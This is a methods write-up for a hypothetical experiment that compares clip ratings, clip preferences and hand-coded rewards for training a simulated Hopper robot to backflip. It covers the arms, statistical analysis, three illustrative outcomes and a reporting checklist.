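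The following hypothetical study tests whether rating clips, comparing clips or writing a reward succeeds most often when someone has half an hour to teach Hopper a backflip.

| Arm | Source of the reward | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 24 newcomers rate single clips on a three-class scale | 72 |
| Preferences | The same 24 people compare clips | 72 |
| Hand-coded | 24 programmers each write and test a formula | 72 |
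| Simulated ratings | A program rates clips using each programmer's formula | 72 |
| Simulated preferences | A program compares clips using the same formulas | 72 |

The last two arms are controls that show what happens when the agent gets a formula's information through labels instead of directly. The program gives 420 ratings or 260 preferences, about as many as people manage in half an hour, with ties and errors set to match those in a pilot.

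Under the budget rule, every person gets 15 minutes of instructions and practice, then 30 minutes of work. Labellers do their two sessions on different days, in random order. During a session, three agents train in parallel on one learned reward and take turns supplying clips. Three new agents train on each programmer's final formula. Every agent trains for four million simulated steps, and each method gets the same number of tuning attempts on pilot data.

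In an added condition, another 24 people label the same 420 stored clips in two sessions. In one session they rate every clip, and in the other they compare 260 random pairs that together include every clip at least once. The experimenter then trains separate agents on all 420 ratings, on a random 260 of those ratings, and on the 260 preferences. These agents will probably perform worse than those in the main arms because nobody labels their new behaviour, but this disadvantage applies to all three label sets.

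Each agent is tested as it is at the end of training, whatever it looks like. The primary outcome is the success rate from 50 fixed starting positions that no arm has trained on. An attempt succeeds if, within ten seconds, the robot turns through a full backward circle in the air, lands on its foot and stays upright for one second. A program checks this from the simulator's record. This test would make a poor training reward because successes are too rare early in training.

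Judges who don't know which arm each video comes from check a random tenth of the videos against the program. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar check on physical robots, in which second reviewers went over about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels. Watching videos also reveals how agents fail. On one simulated task in that study, a robot stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 attempts.

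The secondary outcomes are every agent's returns on all 24 formulas and on two rewards fitted to new people's ratings and preferences. The experimenter rescales the returns on each formula so that an untrained agent scores 0 and the agents trained on that formula average 100.

Before training, the next volunteer replaces anyone who misjudges more than one of five obvious clips. After that, the experimenter removes a participant only if the software breaks, and removes that participant from both labelling arms. An agent that never learns counts as a failure.

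The analysis uses one success rate per method from each person's three agents. The experimenter compares the three pairs of main arms using permutation tests with Holm's correction, and bootstraps the confidence intervals. Both procedures permute or resample by person. If a pilot suggests that the difference between ratings and preferences has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across people, 24 people will usually be enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. Detecting a difference half as large would take 96 people.

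The experimenter could instead recruit labellers one at a time and apply N-SCORE to each person's two success rates. With ξ at its maximum of 1, a one-sided test would need roughly ten people to detect a true difference of 40 percentage points, but about 30 to detect a difference of 15. Early stopping would therefore help mainly if one method is far better than the other.

### Three possible results

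In one possible result, the hand-coded arm wins only on its own reward:

| Arm | Success rate | Return on the programmers' formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 41% | 100 |
| Ratings | 63% | 70 |
| Preferences | 60% | 66 |
| Simulated ratings | 39% | 93 |
| Simulated preferences | 42% | 95 |

Ratings lead hand-coding by 22 points on success, with an interval of 7 to 37, and preferences lead it by 19, with an interval of 4 to 34. The experimenter can claim that newcomers with half an hour of labelling taught backflips more reliably than programmers with half an hour of coding. The hand-coded agents' high return shows that they learned what the formulas rewarded. The simulated arms also scored high on the formulas but succeeded about as rarely as the hand-coded agents, so the formulas probably left out something that a clean landing needs. The study can't rule out that programmers with two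 days would have included it. Ratings lead preferences by 3 points, with an interval of −10 to 16, so the study doesn't show which of the two works better.

Alternatively, ratings might win at equal minutes but not at equal labels. Suppose ratings reach 64% in the main study and preferences 47%, a difference of 17 points with an interval of 4 to 30. The added condition gives these results:

| Labels on the same stored clips | Success rate |
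|---|---|
| 420 ratings (30 minutes) | 55% |
| 260 ratings (about 19 minutes) | 42% |
| 260 preferences (30 minutes) | 40% |

A team that pays by the hour and uses these tools should choose ratings. But the experimenter can't claim that a rating teaches the agent more than a preference does. With equal numbers of labels, the difference is 2 points, with an interval of −11 to 15. That interval is consistent with a real advantage in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the labels are equally informative. Removing 160 ratings lowered performance by 13 points, which suggests that faster labeling explains most of the lead. The experimenter should report an interval for that drop as well. A faster tool for comparing clips could remove the advantage of ratings.

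Finally, preferences might produce the best single run but fewer successes. Suppose the best preference agent lands all 50 backflips and the best rating agent lands 47, while the averages are 46% for preferences and 63% for ratings. The profile shows how both can be true:

| Agents with a success rate above | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 of 72 | 42 of 72 |
| 50% | 51 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
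| 80% | 17 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| 95% | 0 of 72 | 9 of 72 |

A team that can run only one session should choose ratings, because 30 of the 72 preference agents are nearly useless. Nine preference agents are excellent, and no ratings agents are. If all the agents were independent, this would be strong evidence that preferences can produce better agents than ratings can. But if the nine came from four people's sessions, the comparison is four people against none, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. It would be reasonable to run a second study with new people to find out whether preferences more often produce excellent agents, and what those four did differently.

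### A reporting checklist

- State the question and the group of people, tasks and algorithms that the claim covers.
- Give the budget for each arm in minutes, labels, clips, simulated steps and tuning attempts.
- Give the numbers of people, label sets, runs, checkpoints and test episodes separately, and name the one that the analysis counts.
- Publish the success definition, checkpoint rule, exclusion rule and stopping rule with the date on which you fixed them.
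- Describe how the simulated raters set class boundaries, ties and errors.
- Report each difference with its interval, and correct for the number of comparisons.
- Show every person's result, including the failures, and release the individual scores.
- Score all agents on every reward, and give the version of any hand-coded one.
- Label any analysis that you thought of after seeing the results.
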